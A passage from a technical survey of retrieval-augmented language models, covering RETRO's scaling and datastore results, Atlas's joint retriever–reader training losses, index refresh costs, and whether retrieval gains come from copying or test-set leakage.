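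Because RETRO's retriever is frozen, it never learns which passages help the model. It uses BERT, which was not trained for search, and there is evidence that better neighbours were available. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) trained their own RETRO with about 630 million parameters, replacing BERT with a frozen embedding model designed for similarity search. Perplexity was 14.00 with retrieval switched off and 10.87 with it on. When they replaced embedding search with BM25 at test time, without changing the model, perplexity fell to 8.95. Only 17.6% of BM25's top four neighbours appeared among the embedding retriever's top 100.

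This is a large effect for a change that requires no training, although running BM25 on a very large datastore takes a lot of compute. The experiment measured only perplexity, so it did not test whether the neighbours BM25 found would help with answering questions. Part of their value may come from letting the model copy words.

### How much is retrieval worth?

Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with similar models without retrieval, using bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better, as with perplexity, but unlike perplexity, the score does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The table gives results for C4, a collection of web pages, and for 23 Wikipedia articles that were new or heavily edited in September 2021, after the researchers had collected the datastore.

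| Parameters without / with retrieval | C4, without | C4, with | New Wikipedia text, without | New Wikipedia text, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132M / 172M | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 368M / 425M | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1.3B / 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0B / 7.5B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On C4, the 172-million-parameter RETRO beats the 1.3-billion-parameter model without retrieval, and the 425-million-parameter RETRO beats the one with 7 billion. These results are the basis for the claim that adding retrieval helps about as much as using ten times the parameters. The gain from retrieval is 15–16% at every model size.

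The gain on the new Wikipedia text is also steady, but only 6–7%. Each RETRO model does slightly worse than the next larger model without retrieval, which has two to five times as many parameters. Retrieval helps least on news summaries, where the input already contains the article being summarised. The largest model improves only from 0.52 to 0.50 there.

On the Pile, a varied collection of texts, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO beat Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, on 10 of the 16 subsets tested, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on 9. Its lead was especially large on computer code and on old books from Project Gutenberg. Retrieval hardly helped on mathematics problems and chat logs.

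These results depend heavily on the size of the datastore. RETRO retrieved from 600 billion tokens in training, and the researchers expanded this to 1.75 trillion for evaluation without retraining the model. For the largest model on C4, a datastore of 4 billion tokens gave no measurable improvement:

| Datastore (tokens) | Bits per byte on C4, 7.5B model |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.78 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 |
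| 180 billion | 0.75 |
| 360 billion | 0.74 |
| 900 billion | 0.71 |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.66 |

Roughly doubling the datastore from 900 billion tokens gave about 40% of the total gain, rather than the diminishing returns one would normally expect. One possible reason is that a larger datastore is more likely to contain a near-copy of the test text.

The tenfold figure seems to depend on the full datastore. With 360 billion tokens, the smallest RETRO scored 0.92 on C4, the same as a model without retrieval that had about twice as many parameters. Wang and colleagues got a similar result at NVIDIA, where they rebuilt RETRO because DeepMind had not released its code or trained models. With a datastore of 330 billion tokens, their RETRO with 410 million parameters reached a perplexity of 10.06, slightly better than the 10.18 of a standard GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, about three times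 as many. Training with retrieval took 12–26% more GPU time.

### Adding retrieval to a trained model

An existing language model can be converted into a RETRO model without retraining it from scratch. Borgeaud and colleagues took pre-trained language models, froze their weights, and added a neighbour encoder and cross-attention layers. In the largest model, the new parts made up less than 10% of the weights. Training them required 6 million sequences, or 3% of the number used in pre-training. These models did much better than the originals and nearly as well as RETRO models trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, they performed exactly as before, because the original weights had not changed.

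*InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) applied this method, called retrofitting, to a GPT model with 43 billion parameters. The model trained on another 100 billion tokens while retrieving from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. The added parts brought it to 48 billion parameters, and the whole process took only 2.58% more GPU time than training the GPT model on the same amount of text. Across the sizes tested, RETRO's perplexity was comparable to that of GPT models four times larger.

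Borgeaud and colleagues consistently preferred to freeze the original weights, partly because training all the weights made the model worse when retrieval was off. But Wang and colleagues got lower perplexity by training all the weights in a test with an 823-million-parameter model. Freezing is the safer choice if the model must also work without a datastore.

### Does the gain last as models grow?

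Borgeaud and colleagues tested models only up to 7.5 billion parameters. *InstructRetro* reports that the difference in perplexity between GPT and RETRO did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. In the earlier NVIDIA reproduction, however, the reduction in perplexity from retrieval fell from 27% in the smallest model to 24% and 20% in the next two sizes.

Recent results on retrieval through the prompt are also mixed. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, gave models passages from their own pre-training data and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They calculated that matching these scores without retrieval would take 5.3 times as much training compute for the smallest model, 7.2 times for the next, but only 2.9 times for the largest.

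In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Which models gained most from retrieval depended on the measure. Smaller models gained more in the probability they gave to the correct answer, while larger models gained more in multiple-choice accuracy. A steady gain in bits per byte therefore does not imply a steady gain in correct answers.

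Singh and colleagues also found that a small datastore, with one token for each model parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed. On C4, by contrast, a datastore of 4 billion tokens did nothing for RETRO's 7.5-billion-parameter model. The results may differ because Singh and colleagues tested benchmark questions, which a few relevant passages may be enough to answer, while RETRO was tested on predicting arbitrary web text. Singh and colleagues' datastores also had at most about 20 billion tokens, far fewer than the datastores with which RETRO made most of its gains.

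### The weak result on Natural Questions

To test question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO on Natural Questions. They used DPR to find 20 Wikipedia passages for each question and fed them to the neighbour encoder. They padded the prompt on the left to fill exactly one chunk, so the model could use the passages from the first token of the answer.

RETRO scored 45.5 on exact match, compared with 30.4 for a similar closed-book model. It also beat REALM and RAG, but those systems are much smaller. Fusion-in-Decoder, which is built on T5 and also used DPR passages, scored 51.4. Giving RETRO more than 20 passages did not help.

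Borgeaud and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that RETRO makes too little use of its encoder. T5's encoder and decoder learn to work together throughout pre-training, and the decoder depends on the encoder for its input. RETRO's main model, however, can predict most text reasonably well from the preceding words. The researchers suggested that future work find ways to make it rely more on the retrieved text.

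The NVIDIA reproduction provides good evidence that the retrieved passages contained useful information that RETRO was failing to get through its encoder. Wang and colleagues' own RETRO scored 40.9 on Natural Questions. Their variant RETRO++, which puts the top passage directly into the main model's input and leaves the others in the encoder, scored 54.1. An ordinary GPT model fine-tuned with retrieved passages in its input scored 50.9.

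*InstructRetro* supports the same conclusion. After training the 48-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, Wang and colleagues put retrieved passages in the prompt and compared results with the encoder on and off. Without fine-tuning on Natural Questions, the model scored 38.6 on that benchmark with the encoder and 38.9 without it. This is weaker evidence, because the encoder had also been off during instruction training. Still, the version without the encoder beat a GPT model with the same training data and kind of prompt, which scored 37.0. Pre-training with retrieval had apparently made the main model slightly better at using passages in its prompt, even with the parts RETRO had added switched off.

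## How does Atlas train its retriever and reader together?

Atlas trains its reader to predict missing text from retrieved passages, and its retriever to favour the passages that helped the reader most. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built Atlas to find out whether a model can learn a task from a few dozen examples without storing large amounts of knowledge in its weights. They started from an existing retriever, Contriever, and an existing reader design, Fusion-in-Decoder.

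### A retriever that learns without questions

Contriever needs only plain documents for training, whereas DPR needed questions paired with passages that answer them. In *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) relied on the fact that two pieces of one document usually have more in common than pieces of different documents. They cut two random spans from a document, deleted about 10% of the tokens, and embedded both spans with the same BERT network. The loss has the same form as DPR's, with spans from other documents as the wrong passages.

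The two spans can overlap, so the network also learns that shared words are useful evidence. ORQA's inverse cloze task also allowed some overlap, but Izacard and colleagues found that random spans worked better.

Contriever also compares each span with a very large number of wrong ones. It keeps vectors from earlier batches in a queue, which held up to 131,072 of them in the researchers' tests. These vectors would soon be out of date if the rapidly changing network had produced them. A second copy of the network therefore computes them, and its weights $\theta_k$ follow the main network's weights $\theta_q$ slowly:

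$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

On Natural Questions, Contriever's top 20 passages contained an answer for 67.8% of questions. The figure was 50.9% for a retriever trained with the inverse cloze task, 62.9% for BM25 and 78.4% for DPR. Contriever is weaker than DPR, which was trained on labelled passages, but it gives joint training a much better start than the inverse cloze task gave REALM.

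### Joining the passages in the decoder

The reader is a T5 model, which has two halves. The encoder turns the input into vectors, and the decoder generates the output token by token while attending to those vectors. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, changed how the passages enter this model. The encoder processes each passage $p_i$ separately, together with the question. The system then joins all the resulting vectors into one long sequence for the decoder:

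$$a = D\big([E(p_1); \dots; E(p_n)]\big)$$

Encoding the passages separately saves much computation because the computation needed for attention in the encoder grows with the square of the input's length. With 100 passages of 250 tokens, one long input would have 25,000 tokens and 625 million pairs of tokens to compare. Separate encoding reduces this to 100 × 250², or 6.25 million pairs. Doubling the number of passages then doubles the number of pairs instead of quadrupling it.

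The drawback is that the encoder can't compare one passage with another, so the decoder has to combine all the evidence. This seems to work well. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised exact match by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA, while most readers that copy spans peak at around 10 to 20 passages. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages doesn't affect the output, because the encoder has no information about a passage's place in the list.

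REALM's way of training the retriever doesn't work with Fusion-in-Decoder. In REALM, the probability of the answer is a sum over passages, weighted by their retrieval probabilities, so training on the answer also adjusts those probabilities. A Fusion-in-Decoder reader receives the passages as text and computes a single probability for the answer. The retrieval scores determine which passages it receives but aren't part of that calculation, so the retriever gets no gradient from the answer's probability and needs a separate loss.

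### Four losses for the retriever

Izacard and colleagues compared four such losses. Each uses the reader to judge the top $K$ passages $d_1, \dots, d_K$, and each updates only the retriever. The retriever's own distribution over these passages is a softmax of its scores, with a temperature $\theta$ that controls how sharply it favours the best ones:

$$p_{\mathrm{RETR}}(d_k \mid q) = \frac{e^{s(d_k,q)/\theta}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(d_j,q)/\theta}}$$

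**Attention distillation** assumes that a passage is useful if the decoder attends strongly to it. Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced the method in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, averaging the attention scores over all the tokens of a passage and all the decoder's layers. They first checked that these scores identified useful passages. Their reader scored 48.2 with 100 DPR passages, 42.9 with DPR's top ten, and 46.8 with the ten passages that received the most attention.

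Atlas also accounts for the size of the vector that each token contributes, since a token with a high attention weight but a tiny vector has little effect. A softmax turns the averages into a target distribution, and training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the retriever's distribution is from the target. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts the method to decoder-only readers by using the attention between output tokens and passages within the decoder.

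**EMDR²**, from Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, brings back REALM's sum. The reader still learns from all the passages together. For the retriever's loss alone, it also computes the likelihood of the answer $a$ given each passage by itself, and training maximises

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid q, d_k)\; p_{\mathrm{RETR}}(d_k \mid q)$$

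**Perplexity distillation** uses the same single-passage likelihoods, but turns them directly into a target distribution and minimises the KL divergence from it:

$$p_k = \frac{p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid q, d_k)}{\sum_{j} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid q, d_j)}$$

**Leave-one-out perplexity distillation** (LOOP) removes one passage at a time and measures how much worse the prediction gets. The target probability of passage $d_k$ is proportional to $1/p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}_K \setminus d_k)$, where $\mathcal{D}_K \setminus d_k$ is the set without that passage. If the answer's likelihood is 0.3 without passage A, 0.6 without B and 0.6 without C, the targets are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

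LOOP gives the reader nearly the same input it normally gets, whereas EMDR² and perplexity distillation give it one passage at a time, so they can miss two passages that are useful only in combination. However, LOOP undervalues two passages that contain the same fact, because removing either one does little harm. It also needs more computation, since with 20 passages the reader has to process 20 sets of 19.

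### Perplexity distillation against REALM's rule

The three passages from the REALM example show how perplexity distillation differs from REALM's rule. Minimising the KL divergence changes each passage's score in proportion to its target minus its current retrieval probability. At temperature 1, the updates are:

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Answer likelihood | Target, perplexity distillation | Update | Target, REALM and EMDR² | Update |
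|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The answer likelihoods happen to add up to 1, so they are also the targets for perplexity distillation. REALM's rule multiplies each likelihood by the passage's current retrieval probability, then scales the products to add up to 1, which gives targets of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. EMDR² gives the same updates because its loss has the same form.

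REALM's target therefore depends partly on the probability the retriever already gives each passage, which favors passage B. Perplexity distillation leaves those probabilities out of its target (in statistical terms, it uses a uniform prior), so training shifts probability from B to A.

The two methods differ most on useful passages with very low scores. If A's retrieval probability were 0.001, with B and C sharing the rest in the same proportions, A's update would be less than 0.002 under REALM's rule and 0.599 under perplexity distillation. With either method, A must be among the $K$ retrieved passages to receive an update.

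Perplexity distillation stops changing the retrieval probabilities once they reach 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas EMDR² keeps moving probability towards passage A until A has all of it. The likelihood of a long output may hardly change from one passage to another. Perplexity distillation's targets are then almost equal and give the retriever little training signal, which is one reason for adjusting the temperature.

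### The cost of a fresh index

Training the passage encoder makes the stored vectors out of date, as in REALM. Izacard and colleagues estimated what it costs to recompute them. Let $N$ be the number of passages in the datastore, $B$ the batch size, $K$ the number of passages per example and $R$ the number of steps between refreshes. $P_{\mathrm{RETR}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{LM}}$ are the parameter counts of the retriever and the reader. The extra cost as a share of the reader's training cost is

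$$\frac{N \times P_{\mathrm{RETR}}}{4 \times B \times K \times P_{\mathrm{LM}} \times R}$$

The factor of 4 is there because a training step costs about four times as much as simply running the reader. With a 3-billion-parameter reader, the retriever is about 25 times smaller, and the expression becomes $N / (100 \times B \times K \times R)$. For 37 million Wikipedia passages, a batch of 64, 20 passages per example and a refresh every 1,000 steps, this is

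$$\frac{37{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 64 \times 20 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.29$$

An overhead of about 30% is acceptable in pre-training. But fine-tuning on a few examples is so short that, by the same formula, one refresh during a run of 50 steps with a batch size of 32 would take nearly 12 times as much computation as the run itself.

Re-ranking is one of two options that take less compute than refreshing the full index. The system retrieves more passages than it needs from the outdated index, embeds them again with the current retriever, and passes the best ones to the reader. Retrieving ten times as many passages as the reader uses adds about 10% to the compute. Re-ranking corrects the order of the retrieved passages but can't recover a passage that the old index ranked too low to be retrieved, so long training runs still need occasional index refreshes.

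Query-side fine-tuning freezes the passage encoder and trains only the query encoder, as REALM and RAG do in their own fine-tuning. The stored vectors remain valid, so there is no extra cost. On Natural Questions, the options compare as follows:

| Fine-tuning of the retriever | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with index refreshes | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| Re-ranking the top 100 | 44.2 | 47.1 |
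| Query side only | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| None | 36.8 | 38.0 |

Re-ranking performs as well as full index refreshes and takes much less computation. With 64 training examples, training only the query encoder works at least as well as training the whole retriever, perhaps because adjusting fewer weights reduces overfitting, but it works less well with 1,024. Atlas therefore trains only the query encoder on small training sets and the whole retriever on larger ones.

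Another way to avoid refreshing the index is to search one that doesn't depend on the retriever's weights. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this during training by matching query vectors against a fixed record of the tokens in each document.

The index also needs a lot of memory. Atlas's full datastore combines Wikipedia with about 350 million passages from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Its vectors take up 587 gigabytes of graphics memory, which Izacard and colleagues reduced to 50 gigabytes through compression without a serious loss of accuracy. In a post about the released code, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2023) show how to fine-tune a Wikipedia version on two graphics processors instead of eight, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

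### Most of the gain comes from teaching the reader

Atlas is pre-trained to fill in masked spans that average three tokens. It chooses the spans at random, whereas REALM masks names and dates. Both systems remove the original passage from the retrieved results. Two other tasks, generating the second half of a text from the first and generating a Wikipedia section from its title, worked almost as well for Atlas. The comparison did not include REALM's method of masking names and dates.

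To measure what joint pre-training adds, Izacard and colleagues trained several versions with a 3-billion-parameter reader and then fine-tuned them on a small number of questions. The scores are exact match on Natural Questions:

| Pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| Retrieval, but no joint pre-training | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Fixed retriever | 39.9 | 45.3 |
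| Attention distillation | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| EMDR² | 43.3 | 44.9 |
| Perplexity distillation | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| LOOP | 41.8 | 47.1 |

Pre-training the reader on retrieved passages while keeping the retriever fixed gives by far the largest gain, raising the score from 9.0 to 39.9. Attaching Contriever to T5 and fine-tuning on 64 questions hardly helps without this step, because the reader has not learned to use the passages. Also training the retriever during pre-training, with perplexity distillation, adds another 5 points, but it adds nothing when fine-tuning uses 1,024 examples. The researchers conclude that pre-training mainly affects the reader.

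In REALM, by contrast, most of the gain remained when only the retriever kept its pre-trained weights. The difference is probably because REALM began with a weak retriever and fine-tuned on the full set of questions, which was enough to teach a reader to copy spans, whereas Atlas began with a good retriever and had very few questions. The retriever still has to adapt to the task at some stage. When it stayed fixed during fine-tuning, the score fell from 45.0 to 36.8.

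In the table, LOOP does best with 1,024 examples, and the loss with the best average over three tasks also differs between the two training sizes. Izacard and colleagues found no systematic difference between the losses. They chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than EMDR² and attention distillation and needed less computation than LOOP.

A later experiment on proteins supports this reading. *Protriever* (2025) retrieves related protein sequences to predict the effects of mutations. The rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.347 with a frozen retriever, compared with 0.404 when the retriever was trained with EMDR², 0.397 with perplexity distillation and 0.409 with LOOP. Training the retriever mattered much more than the choice of loss. The benefit was probably larger than in Atlas because the frozen protein retriever, unlike Contriever,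 had not been trained for search.

### Strong on facts, weaker on exams

The final Atlas has an 11-billion-parameter reader. It pre-trained for 10,000 steps with 20 passages per example, re-ranking the top 100 and refreshing the index every 2,500 steps. The table compares it with large closed-book models of the time, using exact match for Natural Questions and accuracy for MMLU:

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions, 64 examples | MMLU, 5 examples per subject |
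|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 11B | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175B | 29.9 | 43.9 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280B | 28.2 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70B | 35.5 | 67.5 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540B | 39.6 | – |

Atlas's 42.4 is lower than the smaller test model's 45.0 because the earlier experiments used a filtered version of Natural Questions that leaves out questions whose answers aren't in Wikipedia. The comparison with the closed-book models is also uneven, because Atlas was fine-tuned on the examples, while the other models only received examples in their prompts.

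With the full training set, Atlas scored 60.4, compared with 55.9 for the best earlier system. Retrieving from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia raised this to 64.0, while a December 2021 copy gave 59.6. The questions date from around 2018, and some answers have changed since. For example, the reference answer for when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022. Part of the score therefore depends on matching the datastore to the date of the test.

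Atlas scored 47.9 on MMLU, almost 20 points below Chinchilla. That score came from running each question four times with the answer letters rearranged, to cancel out the model's bias toward particular letters. Without this step, it scored 43.4. A closed-book T5 of the same size scored 36.1, so retrieval helped, but not enough to match Chinchilla, which had six times as many parameters and used 14 times as much training compute.

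The obvious explanation is that retrieval supplies knowledge but not reasoning. A typical Natural Questions item asks for one fact, which a passage may state outright. MMLU includes mathematics, law and logical fallacies, where the reader model often has to do most of the reasoning itself even with a relevant passage. Gopher fits this pattern, with the lowest score in the table on Natural Questions and the second highest on MMLU.

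But Atlas's gap to Chinchilla is smallest in science and mathematics, at 16 points, and largest in the social sciences, at 25. If reasoning were the whole problem, the gap should be largest in science and mathematics. Training on exam questions also accounts for some of the difference, since the same Atlas model scored 66.0 after training on 95,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from other datasets. The safer conclusion is that, as of 2022, a datastore could replace many of the facts stored in a much larger model, but not everything else that the larger model had learned.

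All of these closed-book models are well out of date, so we can infer little about current systems from the rankings. More recent evidence also makes it harder to separate what a model knows from its ability to use that knowledge. When Singh and colleagues let models retrieve text from their own training data, the models kept 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new text. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the information in the input when they needed it, even though they had seen it before.

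## Does the benefit come from copying retrieved text?

Most of RETRO's gain in predicting text seems to come from words that also appear in the retrieved passages, and part of it comes from near-copies of the test text in the retrieval database. The gain is still useful, since users often want the model to copy. Pre-training with retrieval also changes the model's weights, and some of the benefit remains when researchers remove the part of the model that reads the retrieved text.

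### Why leakage flatters a model with retrieval

An ordinary language model benefits from leaked test text only if it has memorised some of it, but a model with retrieval can look the text up during the test. If RETRO's datastore contains a copy of a test article, the first 64 tokens can lead the retriever to the matching passage in that copy, and the text that follows the passage contains the next 64 tokens. The model can repeat this through the article and score very well without having learned anything an ordinary model hasn't.

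Borgeaud and colleagues tried to keep test text out of RETRO's datastore by removing training documents that closely resembled a test document. For each pair, they divided the number of 13-token sequences the documents shared by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined, and removed the training document if the result was 0.8 or higher. This catches full copies but misses many partial ones. A web page that contains an entire test article and an equal amount of other text scores only about 0.5, so it stays in the datastore.

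The results on WikiText-103, the benchmark of Wikipedia articles, suggest that a lot got through:

| Datastore | Tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of MassiveText | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 is implausibly low for encyclopedia text the model had never seen. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the result partly to overlap that their filter missed. They had removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, but other websites often republish Wikipedia text.

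Filtering the search results takes less computation than filtering the whole datastore. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) filters the results and proves that the model receives the same documents either way, as long as the initial search returns enough of them.

Leakage is harder to control when a model searches the live web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. A search may return URLs that reveal the benchmark's name, it may return the article the question was based on, or it may return a page with both the question and its answer, so that the agent only has to copy the answer.

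### RETRO's test for leakage

Borgeaud and colleagues also measured how much of RETRO's gain depends on leakage. They split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the ten closest neighbours of each chunk from the training data. They then found the longest run of consecutive tokens that the chunk shared with any of these neighbours. If this run has $s$ tokens and the chunk has $m$, the overlap is $r = s/m$. They computed bits per byte using only the chunks with an overlap of at most $\alpha$:

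$$\mathrm{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} \ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} N(C)}$$

Here $\ell(C)$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode chunk $C$, and $N(C)$ is the chunk's length in bytes. Lowering $\alpha$ removes the chunks with the most overlap. If a model's score gets much worse as $\alpha$ falls, the model was relying on leakage.

On C4 and WikiText-103, the scores of both kinds of model worsened as the overlap limit tightened, and RETRO's worsened faster. But RETRO still beat the ordinary model at the strictest limit, $\alpha = 12.5\%$, where chunks share fewer than 8 consecutive tokens with their neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO can generalise from its weights and the retrieved text together, and that leakage explains only "a modest fraction" of its gains.

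Their results on new text support the claim that some of the gain is real. They tested on Wikipedia articles from September 2021, after removing by hand any new articles that strongly overlapped with the training data. Retrieval still gave a gain of 6–7%, compared with 15–16% on C4. Leakage may explain much of the difference, though a datastore is also likely to contain less text that is relevant to recent events.

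The 8-token limit is a weaker safeguard than it seems because it restricts only the longest shared run, not the total overlap. A 64-token chunk could consist almost entirely of shared seven-token runs and still pass.

### Sorting the gain by token

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at single tokens instead of chunks. They rebuilt RETRO and gave each test token an overlap value $n$, the length of the longest run of tokens ending with that token that also appears in a retrieved neighbour. If the test text and a neighbour both contain "opened to the public in 1851", and each word is one token, then "1851" has an overlap of at least 6. If the test text has "1862" instead, and no neighbour contains "1862", that token has an overlap of 0.

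They then compared the model's loss on each token with retrieval on and off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by 3% on Wikipedia. With retrieval on, the average loss at an overlap of 5 was 6% of the loss at an overlap of 0. Retrieval helped on balance at every overlap above 0, and at 3 or more it almost never hurt. At an overlap of 0 it helped with some tokens but hurt slightly on balance. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying.

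In a related study, Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that the gain from retrieval correlates more strongly with shared words than with similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between the gain on a chunk and its token overlap with the neighbours was 0.49, compared with 0.33 for embedding similarity. The two studies have the same four authors and use the same RETRO implementation, so this isn't independent confirmation.

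### Which conclusion is better supported?

Norlund and colleagues' result undermines the argument that a gain with fewer than 8 shared tokens must come from generalisation, because even very short overlaps reduced the loss. But it doesn't show that the gain is mostly leakage, because a passage that supplies a fact usually contains the word that expresses it. In the REALM example about the equilateral triangle, "Fermat" would count as an overlapping token, even though the passage was about a different polygon and the model had to recognise that it was relevant.

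In the Buckingham Palace example, the retrieved sentence only indicates the country, and the model has to supply "pounds" from its own knowledge of British currency. The gain would therefore fall on a token with an overlap of 0. If RETRO often combined retrieved text with stored knowledge in this way, we would expect a net gain on such tokens, but Norlund and colleagues found none.

However, their way of sorting tokens could hide a small gain of this kind. The overlap value depends on the token that actually comes next, so it is high for successful copies and low for failed ones. If the model predicts "1851" and the next token is "1862", the error counts against a token with an overlap of 0. The slightly negative result for such tokens may therefore combine some benefit from generalisation with harm from wrong guesses.

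The experiment was also small. The model resembled RETRO's 425-million-parameter version, and the datastore had 52 billion tokens, about 3% of the size of RETRO's. A larger model might be better at combining retrieved passages with what it learned in training, while a larger datastore would probably contain more text to copy. The comparison model was the same RETRO with retrieval switched off, rather than a model trained without retrieval, but this probably matters less. If switching retrieval off makes RETRO worse than a model trained without it, the experiment overstates the gain from retrieval, and a better comparison would make the result at an overlap of 0 more negative.

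Overall, the evidence suggests that RETRO's gain in bits per byte comes mainly from copying, at least at this scale. It is much less clear how much of that copying is leakage and how much is legitimate use of a relevant passage.

### When copying is the right behaviour

Copying retrieved text can be useful when someone wants the original. Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the opening lines of *Hamlet*. With retrieval, it continued with Shakespeare's text, making only a few mistakes. Without retrieval, it invented dialogue in roughly the right style and ended up repeating "Approach me not".

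The same is true for someone who needs the wording of a law, the dose on a drug label or the exact name of a function in a software library. In these cases a paraphrase or a plausible guess can do harm, and a word-for-word copy is easier to check against its source. Doostmohammadi and colleagues similarly argue that if RETRO's datastore is meant to serve as the model's external memory, word-matching search suits it better because it finds more text that the model can reuse.

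Copying helps less when no passage states the answer and the model must combine several facts. Low perplexity that comes from copying is weak evidence of how well the model would combine them.

### Overlap also teaches the model to use retrieval

RETRO may need substantial overlap between the input and its retrieved neighbours during training to learn to use the neighbours at all. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, added retrieval to a 345-million-parameter GPT model and trained several versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the input chunk. At test time, every version received its normal neighbours.

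Versions limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens gained little from retrieval, and their perplexity stayed at 10 or higher. When the limit was 38 or more, perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6. These versions also scored about twice as high on Natural Questions, but still reached only about 11 on exact match.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the input. This cut the training needed by about 40% without lowering the Natural Questions scores, though the best perplexity rose to 6.1. Overlap alone doesn't fully explain when a model starts using retrieval. Without paraphrases, the version limited to fewer than 38 shared tokens had learned to use retrieval with an average overlap of 28. With paraphrases, the version limited to fewer than 25 had a higher average overlap, about 36, but still failed to learn.

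ORQA likewise did best when its training included some exact matches, but not too many.

### Removing the encoder

If the benefit came only from copying through RETRO's retrieval encoder, removing the encoder should eliminate it. *InstructRetro* (Wang et al.) partly tests this by comparing a retrieval-trained model, with and without its encoder, to a GPT model trained on the same data without retrieval. All versions received the relevant passages in their prompts.

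The retrieval-trained model did 7% better than the comparison model with its encoder removed and 6% better with the encoder on, averaged over eight question-answering and reading tasks. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 53.5 would count as 7%. On four sets of questions that need longer answers, the average gain was 10% with or without the encoder.

The benefit in these tests therefore comes from the weights of the main model. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieval made the model better at using information in its context, and the gains fit this explanation. The model improved by about 11% on NarrativeQA and 10% on NewsQA, which supply the text each question is about. On TriviaQA, where the system had to retrieve the passages itself, the scores were almost identical, at 78.3 and 78.1. If training with retrieval had mainly added stored facts, the TriviaQA score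 should have risen more.

The encoder was off during instruction training, so this result doesn't show that the encoder is useless in general. It also doesn't show that the model can do without retrieval, because the prompt still contained the retrieved passages.

### What pre-training with retrieval does to the weights

A model that can look facts up during training has less reason to memorise them. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, tested this by simulating a perfect retriever. Their models predicted masked words in Wikipedia text, and a separate encoder gave them a paraphrase of the complete passage. The paraphrases kept the meaning but shared little of the wording, which made it hard to copy whole phrases. After training, the researchers replaced the connection to the encoder with a simple linear layer and tested the language model alone. The largest model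 had 98 million parameters:

| Test | Pre-trained without retrieval | Pre-trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia (T-REx) | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Facts from SQuAD | 32.1 | 15.8 |
| Grammatical relations, read from the model's vectors | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Grammatical relations, read from its attention | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 46.0 | 37.5 |

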